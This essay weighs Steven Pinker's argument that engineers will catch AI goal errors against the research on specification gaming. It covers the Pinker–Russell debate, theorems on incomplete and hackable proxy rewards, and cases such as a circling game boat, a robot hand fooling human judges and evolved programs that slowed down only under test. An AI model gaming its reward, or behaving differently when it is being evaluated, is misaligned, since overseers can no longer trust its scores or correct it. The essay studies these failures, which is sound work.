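# Specification gaming and Pinker's claim that engineers will catch AI's goal errors

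## What Pinker said engineers would do, and how to test it

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies the objective its designers stated but defeats what they intended. The worry is much older than AI. In the legend, King Midas gets exactly what he asked for and can no longer eat. Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard University and author of popular books on language, violence and human progress, has argued since 2018 that the gravest fears built on this worry refute themselves. He says engineers design for many goals at once, test a system before they give it power, and keep correcting it afterwards. We can call this view engineering optimism.

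Pinker's critics answer that designers routinely get objectives wrong in ways that testing misses. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who debated Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), and the blogger Scott Alexander, who took up the argument with Pinker in 2026. Both sides can point to examples, so it helps to decide in advance what an example would show.

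### Rewards and proxies

Suppose a company builds a program to answer customers' emails and wants it to solve their problems. Nobody can measure that directly, so the engineers use the number of enquiries closed within a day instead. That number is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want.

The engineers then train the program by reinforcement learning. The program tries many replies and earns a point of reward for each enquiry closed in time. The training procedure adjusts the program to make whatever earned points more likely.

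Suppose the program starts closing enquiries without answering them, or telling each customer to write in again, so that one problem yields three closed enquiries. Its score rises, but the customers are worse off. This is specification gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking when it arises in a system trained by reward, as it does here. The training procedure worked as the engineers built it to, by strengthening the behaviour that scored well.

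The engineers might notice and replace the count with something closer to human judgement. They ask staff to compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. This will stop the empty closures if staff mark them down, but the reward model is still a proxy. If staff like long, apologetic replies and seldom check the facts, the email program can score well with long apologies that get the facts wrong.

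Many AI mistakes are not specification gaming. In 2018, Pinker gave the example of a captioning program that labelled a picture of an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. The program lacked competence, and nothing suggests that it was scoring well by getting the caption wrong. A better program with the same objective might have got it right.

### The argument of 2018 and 2019

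Pinker made the case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in *We're told to fear robots*, an adaptation of the book in Popular Science. Much of the passage concerns a different fear, that a sufficiently clever machine would want to rule. Pinker answers that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In Pinker's view, intelligent humans also desire dominance because natural selection is competitive, but a designed system need not share that desire. Pinker also remarked that no program of the time had moved toward taking over the lab.

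The second fear, the relevant one here, is what Pinker and others call the value alignment problem. People give an AI a goal, and it carries out its own literal interpretation of that goal at the expense of everything else they care about. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. One told to make paper clips might turn all the matter it could reach into paper clips, including human bodies. One told to maximise happiness might put everyone on a dopamine drip or, if it had learned what happiness is from pictures of smiling faces, tile the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

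Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because each depends on two premises that he finds absurd. The first is that the designers would be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. The second is that the machine would be clever enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet make elementary blunders about what its instructions meant. Against the second premise, Pinker also argues from the definition of intelligence. He holds that the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. He writes that only in a television comedy does a robot hear "Kill the light" and shoot the lamp.

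Having dismissed the fantasies, Pinker treats AI like any other technology, one that engineers develop in steps, design to meet several conditions, test before use and keep adjusting. In support, he cites Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about building bridges that stay up, but just about building bridges.

The following year Pinker repeated the argument, nearly word for word, and added evidence in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). The collection took its theme from Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, and Pinker applied Wiener's idea to safety. At the start of the twentieth century, Western societies tolerated shocking rates of injury and death in factories, homes and transport. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to guide a long series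 of regulations, devices and design changes, and fatality rates fell by more than 95 percent, often by 99 percent, from their peaks in the first half of the century. Pinker thinks people who predict AI disaster ignore this history.

The accident record is the only statistical evidence Pinker offers. It is good evidence that societies make dangerous technology safer over several decades. But the statistics that guided those improvements were counts of people hurt or killed by machines that manufacturers had already sold, so the record doesn't support the idea that engineers keep dangerous designs from reaching the public. It also can't show what would happen after an accident too large to learn from, because learning from accidents requires survivors and a second attempt.

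### Four claims to check

Pinker did not number the claims, but the argument rests on four, and each can fail without the others.

Pinker claims that nobody would build a capable system around one crude goal. He gave everyday examples in a 2018 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Steven Pinker*. Car makers wanted cars to go fast but still fitted brakes. A self-driving car taking the shortest route to the airport will not mow down people and fences in a straight line, because nobody means that by the shortest route. To test the claim, one has to look at the score that shaped the system rather than what the designers had in mind, because a team can have many goals and train on only one. The company with the email program cared about accuracy, tone and cost, yet its first reward counted only closed enquiries. A score with several parts can also omit the part that matters.

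In the same interview, Pinker said that testing systems before giving them power is the code of engineering. He said a radical change in engineering culture would be a reason to worry, but he saw no sign of one. He allowed that some engineers might be irresponsible and said that law and regulation should deal with them. Pinker mostly asserts that tests take place, but his conclusion depends on the tests finding the fault. This distinction matters a lot in cases of specification gaming, because a program that earns its score in a way nobody foresaw will also do well on any test that uses the same score.

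Joseph Walker raised another objection, about competition, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, a late 2023 dialogue between Pinker and the physicist David Deutsch. He suggested that the people to worry about are the most reckless developers, and that a race would reward whoever cut corners on safety. Pinker replied that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people, which subjects it to the ordinary constraints of companies and institutions. That is a fair answer to worries about a lone developer, such as a teenager in a basement, but a weaker one to worries about a race, because the companies themselves would be under pressure to cut corners.

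Pinker also claimed that people would correct errors that came to light later. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) contains an early version of this claim, comparing AI safeguards with the common sense that went into food processors, table saws and space heaters. The claim depended on progress in AI being "hype-defyingly slow", which would leave plenty of time for feedback, with humans making the adjustments at every stage. Somebody has to notice the error, somebody with control over the system has to change it, and the change has to hold, all faster than the harm accumulates. The comparison with table saws is much weaker if developers release new systems faster than they understand the old ones.

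One of the four claims is that interpreting intentions is part of intelligence, so a capable system would not misread its instructions. Programmers had similar hopes long before language models. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column in Quanta Magazine, recalls an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user meant after a typing error and was right surprisingly often. Better AI could strengthen this claim more than the other three, since a stronger model should be better at working out what people mean.

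It also has a gap. Pinker argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, but if so, understanding an instruction is not the same as acting on it. The email program might explain correctly what the company hoped for and still close enquiries unanswered, because training reinforced that. Pinker would reply that such a system does not deserve to be called intelligent. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Pinker wrote that an AI with a single goal is certainly artificial but not in the least intelligent. Nobody can refute this as a definition, but it gives no protection, because a company can build and sell a system that doesn't meet it. It is more useful to check whether the systems that companies sell as capable misread instructions, and whether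 they follow the ones they read correctly.

### A strong reading and a modest one

Pinker's texts support two versions of optimism about engineers, and critics and defenders often have different ones in mind. In the strong version, engineers never deploy systems with gross goal errors, meaning errors that lead to behaviour the designers would have rejected at once if someone had described it to them beforehand. In the modest version, such errors do occur, but people fix them before they cause disaster.

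Pinker's letter to Coyne is the clearest statement of the strong reading. He was answering a *Salon* article by Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, who had objected to Pinker's use of Russell, among other things. Pinker accepted that a machine designed only to make paper clips might wreak havoc, and said this was why "no one would ever implement" one. He added that no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, and that even his Cuisinart has a safety guard. He accused Russell and others of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we need safeguards.

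If engineers install safeguards because someone warned them what would happen otherwise, the people who gave the warning are part of the process Pinker praises. In a March 2018 blog post, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Zach Freitas-Groff argued that the two camps hold largely compatible views, since most safety researchers also expect AI to benefit humanity and want to reduce a small chance of disaster. Pinker told Walker that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, just as the engineers who make a bicycle tyre hold air also keep it from blowing out. The remaining dispute is whether ordinary design work will find goal errors or whether someone has to look for them deliberately.

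By 2022 Pinker's emphasis had moved toward the modest reading. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published, Pinker still mocked the scenario in which a future AI receives a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer. But he also listed dangers he called "not conjectural": systems that replace workers may cause mass unemployment, systems that sort people may do so in ways we find invidious, and people may exploit systems built to fool other people. He expected each danger to need its own combination of policies and patches, as falls, fires and drownings do. Only the sorting example comes close to specification gaming. The other two concern systems that work as intended or that somebody misuses.

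Pinker went further in his 2023 interviews. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he complained that fear of new technology ignores the countermeasures that would arise in the real world, such as readers' scepticism, professional rules and tools for detecting machine-written text. He predicted that human feedback would make chatbots' blunders rarer but not eliminate them, because the possibilities are infinite. He was speaking of factual errors, but the reasoning applies to any fault that developers remove one instance at a time. He told Walker that the real safety issues would appear as people built particular systems and saw the harms, many of which "probably can't be anticipated until they're actually built". This is hard to reconcile with the strong reading, because testing before release is a way of anticipating harm.

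Pinker made his largest concession at the end of that year, in Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023). He repeated that a system pursuing one goal at all costs would be artificially stupid, but granted that one might find this kind of stupidity in a single neural network given a goal and trained to achieve it, which is how deep learning works. He regarded deep learning as a fad and hoped for hybrid systems, with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect and overrule. But ChatGPT and its main rivals are trained networks, so if the claim about intentions holds only for the hybrids Pinker would prefer, it offers little reassurance about the systems people use.

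Pinker was arguing about extinction throughout. In Popular Science he wrote that no one can prophesy that a cataclysm will never happen. In 2023 emails to the writer Richard Hanania, part of which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complained that believers in the AI threat pile one dubious assumption on another until they are far beyond experience. He has never denied that software has bugs. A chatbot that flatters its users therefore does not refute his conclusion that AI will not exterminate humanity. It does bear on his reasons, because he dismissed the large scenarios with general claims about how engineers behave and what intelligent systems do, and those claims cover flattering chatbots too. Small cases also need no chain of assumptions, because people can check whether they happened.

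### Five questions for each case

Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable. Some answers support Pinker and some support the critics. Others support neither side, usually because nobody intended the system to be used or because the objective did not cause the failure.

| Question | Favours Pinker | Favours the critics | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone catch the error before release? | Yes, and the developer held the system back or repaired it | No, or the developer saw signs of it and released the system anyway | Nobody planned a release |
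| Who caught it? | The developer's own staff or tests | Users, journalists or outside researchers | A researcher who had set out to produce the error |
| How long did correction take? | Less time than the harm needed to spread | Long enough for the harm to become widespread | Nobody tried, because the system was a demonstration |
| Did it return? | No, through later versions and new uses | Yes, in the same form or a disguised one | No later version exists |
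| What harm did it do? | None, or a nuisance that people could undo | Serious or permanent harm | Harm from misuse or plain incompetence |

When a journalist exposes a fault that the developer's tests missed, Pinker's claim about testing fails in that case. The same event may still support his claim about correction, because he counts media, norms and institutions among the feedback channels that keep technology safe.

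On the third question, Pinker gives no deadline, and his comparison with accident deaths, which took decades to fall, would allow a long time. A fixed number of days would be arbitrary, because a week is a quick response to a ranking formula that slightly misorders search results but a very slow one to an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by operating computers) that is deleting files.

The answers also separate the two readings. If a gross error reaches the public, users complain, and the developer permanently removes it within days, the strong reading is false, but the outcome fits the modest one. If the error comes back in the next version, that is a problem for the modest reading too, even if the harm was slight, because the feedback it relies on did not produce a lasting fix. One clear case is enough to refute the strong reading because it is a claim that something never happens,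 whereas the modest reading is about a general tendency, so only a run of cases can count for or against it.

Counting known cases will not show whether Pinker is right, because evidence is missing on both sides. A developer who finds and fixes an error in testing has little reason to publish it, so Pinker's best evidence tends to go unreported. Errors that nobody has noticed, which would be the critics' best evidence, are also missing.

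## Theoretical arguments about incomplete objectives

Theory can help where evidence is missing, because a mathematical argument does not depend on which failures companies choose to publish. Russell relied on such an argument when he debated AI risk with Pinker on a Future of Life Institute podcast released in June 2020. He said that an AI will tend to push anything its objective omits to an extreme. Other researchers have proved versions of this claim, and their proofs show which conditions it requires.

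### The debate of June 2020

Pinker began by comparing AI to cars, which engineers design not only for speed but also with brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that if engineers give even a car several goals, nobody will give a powerful AI only one. He also argued that putting such an AI in charge of the planet's infrastructure without testing it would be so "self-evidently moronic" that engineers need no warning against it.

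Russell first objected to Pinker's use of the word "intelligent". If the word means behaving as we would wish, an intelligent AI is safe by definition, but the definition doesn't tell anyone how to build one. Engineers do know how to build systems that follow what Russell calls the standard model. They make an optimiser, a program that searches for the actions that score best on some objective, and supply the objective from outside. He said the paper-clip story is a thought experiment about this method and that nobody presents it as a likely end for humanity. It illustrates how bad people are at foreseeing the results of a goal that sounds harmless.

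Pinker replied that investors in AI were not funding optimisers told to cure cancer and given the power to kidnap people. He had taken the cancer example from Russell's book, in which the system gives people tumours to study them. He repeated that a machine with a single goal would be dangerous but not intelligent.

Russell then answered the point about cars. He said that theorists have studied decisions with several goals for more than fifty years, and that even the software Uber uses to get people to the airport balances more than one. But a machine with several goals still has to choose when they conflict, for example when a car could arrive a minute sooner by giving a rougher ride. To settle every such conflict, the designers have to fix how much of one goal is worth how much of another. The machine can then rank all possible futures from best to worst. Adding a goal changes the order,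 but the machine still aims for the top of a single ranking. Russell therefore called the number of goals a "red herring", since what matters is whether the machine ranks futures as people would.

He thought a written objective would never be complete. One with a thousand terms probably omits another million that nobody thought of. His example was the colour of the sky, which no list of human values mentions because nobody is proposing to change it, though plenty of people would be upset if somebody turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser is free to change anything the designers left out, and it will typically push those things to extremes if that improves its score on what they included.

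This answers the car example well. Brakes and mufflers show that engineers think of many things, but Pinker's claim requires them to think of everything important. The catalytic converter counts against the strong reading of his claim, that gross errors never reach the public. American car makers began fitting it widely in the 1970s, after exhaust fumes had polluted cities for decades and the government had tightened the law. But Russell conceded that adding terms to an objective reduces the risk, so the number of goals matters somewhat. The range of things a system can do also matters. A route planner can rank routes badly, but it can't change the color of the sky, and Pinker said he expected engineers to build tools for specific problems.

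Pinker also conceded that perhaps he had overestimated the common sense of AI researchers and they did need a warning about the absurdity of building a super-optimiser. But he still thought nobody would build a system so stupidly designed that it would flood a town to control a water level or drug everyone to make them happy, and that ordinary testing would deal with the realistic failures.

Russell answered with the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. (Russell recalled a fault in multiplication, but the 1994 Pentium bug was in division.) Arithmetic is about the easiest thing to test, because every calculation has a known right answer. Testers of a powerful AI would have to judge whether people will be happy with how the system changes the world. Russell said a mathematical proof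 that the circuit met its specification would have caught Intel's bug. A similar proof for an AI with the wrong objective would only confirm that it pursues that objective.

Pinker's last main argument was that if human reactions are too chaotic for engineers to foresee every failure, they are also too chaotic for an AI to outwit everyone, and that an AI can learn about the physical world only as fast as experiments allow. This is a serious reply to stories of sudden takeover, but it does little to rule out ordinary goal errors, which don't require a highly intelligent machine. Russell pointed to the simple programs that choose what people see on social media. He recalled Yann LeCun, Facebook's AI chief, telling him that the company had dropped clicks as an objective because it was the wrong one.

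Russell also compared the fossil fuel industry to an optimiser that pursues profit and ignores the damage. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm fossil fuels do. But his explanation also describes an incomplete objective, because the price that guides buyers and sellers leaves out harm that people care about.

### Bridges that do not fall down

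Pinker repeatedly quoted Russell to argue against Russell's own position. He again cited Russell's remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, and took it to mean that safety is already part of competent engineering, so AI without idiotic flaws is "just AI".

Pinker and Russell had already disagreed, through other people, about what Russell believes. *Enlightenment Now* lists Russell among the experts who publicly doubt that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, reported an email in which Russell called this "an incorrect characterization". In his letter on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker pointed out in his defense that Russell had also written of "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Pinker took these as reasons to think that the fears had been ill-conceived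 from the start.

Some of Russell's remarks resemble Pinker's argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said there is a "huge economic incentive to get it right", since one or two domestic robots that cooked the family cat would put customers off. This incentive works well when customers can see what went wrong and stop buying. But Russell had also just drafted an open letter urging researchers to look beyond making AI more powerful, and he said he didn't know whether values good enough for one generation of machines would be good enough for more intelligent ones.

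By 2020 Russell was calling the standard model a "completely broken" way to design AI, and he took some of the blame because the first three editions of his textbook had taught it. He couldn't have believed this and also believed that AI researchers already build in safety as bridge engineers do. His remark about bridges fits his other statements much better as an aim, that AI should become a field in which a harmful system counts as a failed design. Pinker quoted the remark fairly but treated it as a description of the field as it is. In the debate, Russell himself drew a comparison with nuclear engineers, who ask what would happen if molten sodium leaked into the water on the turbine side. He said a safety culture consists of people raising such possibilities so that others can design around them.

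### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Russell had made the mathematical claim well before the debate, writing in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective covers only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that this is plausible when a system maximises a quantity, but less obvious when it only has to bring a quantity to an ordinary value. The essay also counts some goals of keeping a quantity steady as dangerous.

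In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved the claim under certain conditions. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's objective includes only *J* of these features, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and its score rises with each feature included. All the features draw on limited resources, so past some point, increasing one means reducing another. Each feature has a minimum value. The robot changes the world in small steps until its score is as high as possible.

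Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the resources it saved on a feature in the objective. This would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

The theorem holds for any incomplete list of features, however long, so adding items such as brakes and mufflers doesn't refute it if the list is still incomplete. The theorem depends on competition for resources. If lowering a feature would free nothing useful to the robot, the robot has no reason to change it.

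Suppose, for example, that the company with the email program can spend 12 units of computing time on each batch of enquiries. It divides them among speed (*a*), politeness (*b*) and accuracy (*c*), so that *a* + *b* + *c* = 12. The first unit spent on any of them does more good than the tenth, which we can represent by valuing each at its square root. The true value to customers is then √*a* + √*b* + √*c*. The company can't easily measure accuracy, so it gives the program the proxy √*a* + √*b*.

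| Speed, politeness, accuracy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

An even split is best for customers, with a proxy score of 4 and a true value of 6. But the program can raise its score by taking time away from accuracy, and it will keep doing so until accuracy gets none. The proxy score and the true value are then both 4.90, so the score has risen by 22 percent and the true value has fallen by 18 percent.

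The table also shows why testing can mislead. If the company starts with the slow, blunt and very accurate program in the first row, optimising the proxy helps customers for a while. Anyone testing the system at that stage would see the score and customer satisfaction rise together, and might reasonably conclude that the proxy was sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls.

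In the email example the damage is limited, because accuracy can't go below zero and the customers still get fast, polite replies. The first theorem doesn't establish how bad the final state will be, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it may not be bad at all. Their second theorem, which deals with severity, applies when changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as is typical when each feature brings diminishing returns. Under that condition, optimising an incomplete objective will eventually lead to an outcome at least as bad as any one could name, provided that a missing feature can fall far enough.

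If logarithms replace the square roots, the true value can fall without limit, because the logarithm of a number does so as the number nears zero. The even split has a true value of 4.16. If the program cuts accuracy to 0.01 and divides the rest equally, the true value is about −1.0, and each further tenfold cut lowers it by another 2.3. Those further cuts add less than 0.002 in total to the program's score, but a thorough optimiser will still make them.

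Whether an omission is a nuisance or a catastrophe therefore depends on how much harm results when the omitted feature is at its lowest value, and on whether the system has the power to push it that low. The theorem assumes that the system has this power. Pinker challenges this assumption when he complains that the disaster stories involve machines with control over the whole planet, and nothing in the mathematics answers that complaint.

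### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Some proxies are simpler than the true reward but never mislead. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible. They compared policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts in every situation. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies for which the proxy scores the first higher and the true reward scores the second higher. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true one.

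"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward is incomplete but unhackable, because no set of rooms that earns the robot more reward is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both of the other rooms, which leaves the owner with one point instead of two.

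Even the two-room reward is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic with a probability of 60 percent scores an average of 0.6 on the proxy and is worth an average of 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy therefore gives a higher score to the option that the owner values less.

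Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if a change in policy that raises the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. They proved that if the system can follow any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score. The first kind of proxy simplifies nothing that matters, and the second gives the system no guidance. The result holds because a policy's expected reward is a sum in which the reward for each action in each situation is weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless two such sums rank policies identically, or one of them is constant, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because small changes are still possible in every direction.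 But with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

This result is weaker evidence against Pinker than it sounds, because the definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever come across them. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot whose reward undervalues solving climate change, which it was never likely to do while learning to wash dishes. They say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid hacking with some care. They also recommend that developers validate a trained system before deployment, which Pinker says engineers do anyway. But they do not think a good score on a learned reward is enough to show that a system is safe.

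*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which a system is reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some base policy, such as typical human driving. On this definition, the email program is reward hacking if the company started from the even split, since the true value fell from 6 to 4.90. If the company had started by spending all 12 units on speed, for a true value of 3.46, the same final state would be an improvement. This comparison is consistent with Pinker's statement in the debate that people should judge AI against fallible humans, not an ideal.

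*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small mistake in an objective can do great harm, so Pinker can't assume that the small errors engineers miss will do little damage. In its example, an agent gets a large reward, *M*, for reaching a goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the designers mistakenly give a reward of *M*/20 to an intermediate state that is useful only as a means to the goal. An agent that stays there collects *M*/20 at every step, while one that reaches the goal and then waits a thousand steps averages only about *M*/1,000 per step. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore never to reach the goal. Because this is a constructed case, it doesn't show how often small errors will be ruinous.

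### Whether people can correct the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved results that favour Pinker. They first assumed that the person writes one objective and never intervenes again, which is not how engineers work. When they changed this assumption, or limited the robot's side effects, harm was no longer guaranteed.

Limiting side effects means making the program leave unchanged any features missing from its objective. Suppose the email company starts with 7 units on speed, 1 on politeness and 4 on accuracy, for a true value of 5.65. If the program may not touch accuracy, its best option is to split the other 8 units evenly between speed and politeness, which raises the true value to 6. Every gain in the score is now also a gain in true value. But the company has to protect things it never thought to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard.

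The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. At each check, the person chooses the features where a small increase would do the most good for the resources it uses. In the first row of the table, these are speed and politeness, so the original proxy is right for now. Once the split is even, a further shift would make accuracy the most valuable feature to add, so the company should change the proxy or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that small steps like these bring steady improvement. Combining revision with limits on side effects leads to the best possible state.

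This is the closest thing to a mathematical defence of the modest reading of Pinker's claim, that people fix goal errors before they cause disaster. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also supports this reading by proving that, under certain conditions, a proxy repaired through feedback won't leave the system doing worse than its starting behaviour. People can also optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for doing this, alongside 2022 work by Gao and colleagues on the effects of optimising a proxy harder.

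But the guarantee for revising the objective holds only under three conditions. First, the robot must not waste resources: it may sacrifice a feature missing from its objective only to gain something the objective includes. Without this condition, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. The robot must also leave people free to change its objective, and it must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

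The theorems show that an incomplete objective fails under strong enough optimisation if nobody intervenes. They don't establish how long that takes or how soon anyone will notice, so they can't be used to determine whether real systems meet the condition on speed. Russell's own forecast depends on people noticing. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because there would probably be early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development.

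Noticing the problem may be the hardest part. The person in the model can see every feature of the world at each check, including the ones missing from the objective. Real designers often leave a feature out because they can't measure it, as with the well-being of a website's community. The company with the email program would have to discover that accuracy had fallen without a measure of accuracy, while the numbers it did collect were improving.

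## Collected cases from games and simulations

Most early recorded cases of specification gaming come from video games and simulations, where researchers can watch everything a program does, including behavior its score doesn't measure, and can easily start again. These are about the best conditions for catching a badly chosen objective.

### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI's researchers were training to play CoastRunners, a video game that most people understand to be about finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward.

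The trained boat went to an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

OpenAI called the boat's circling "harmless and amusing" in a game but thought it pointed to a general problem with easily measured proxies. It suggested training programs to imitate human players, or having people rate what the programs did. It thought even a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

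### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Six months later OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning a reward from human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The model gives every moment of a clip a score and adds the scores up. If the totals for two clips are *A* and *B*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

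exp(*A*) / (exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)).

Two clips with equal total scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen, and a clip that leads by one point has a 73 percent probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. People keep judging new clips as the program's behaviour changes.

The method worked well on goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant backflip.

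The same post describes a failure in training a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The reward was the model's prediction of what human judges would prefer. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges saw a flat picture and couldn't tell how far apart the two were. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

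This case shows that a learned objective can be gamed too, since nobody had written a crude formula for grasping. The judges' view of the scene was limited, and training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp on camera. The program need not have intended to deceive them.

Christiano and colleagues found a different fault when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a program that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns. Pinker describes this kind of continuing correction, and it helped in this case.

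### Creatures, self-copying programs and carbon atoms

Researchers in digital evolution had been telling each other similar stories for decades. They copy a program or simulated creature with random changes, keep the copies that score best on some measure, and repeat this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 that researchers in the field submitted on request.

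In one case, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures jumped, but some were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top. They toppled head first and swung their feet into the air, which raised the block that had started lowest without a jump.

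Charles Ofria's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on testing. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster so that he could study another trait. His system measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs and that the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them.

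Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the normal environment. This helped, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy faster outside it. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

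Correcting the simulation did not always solve the problem. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own well-checked model of the forces between them. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search's result violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

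### Krakovna's list

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, put 30 such examples from several existing lists into a public spreadsheet in April 2018. Readers could submit more through an online form. Krakovna accepted only clear hacks, leaving out solutions that were merely poor. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put the total at around 60.

The list was still open to submissions in March 2026, according to a copy of its page in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the number of cases in the dozens. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated copy of the spreadsheet, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021, so it may lack later additions. Nearly all 62 come from games, simulations and other research projects, and only one concerns a program that writes text. In six, the program exploited a reward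 learned from human judgements or example images.

A few entries show how ordinary the goals were:

| Intended goal | What earned reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stack a red Lego block on a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | The robot arm turned the red block upside down |
| Ride a bicycle to a target | Staying upright and moving closer, with no penalty for moving away | The bicycle circled the target |
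| Drive a robot vacuum cleaner without bumping into things | Speed, with a penalty for touching the bumper sensors | It drove backwards, because it had no sensors behind |
| Repair a faulty sorting program | Passing tests that the output was in order | The repaired program always returned an empty list |

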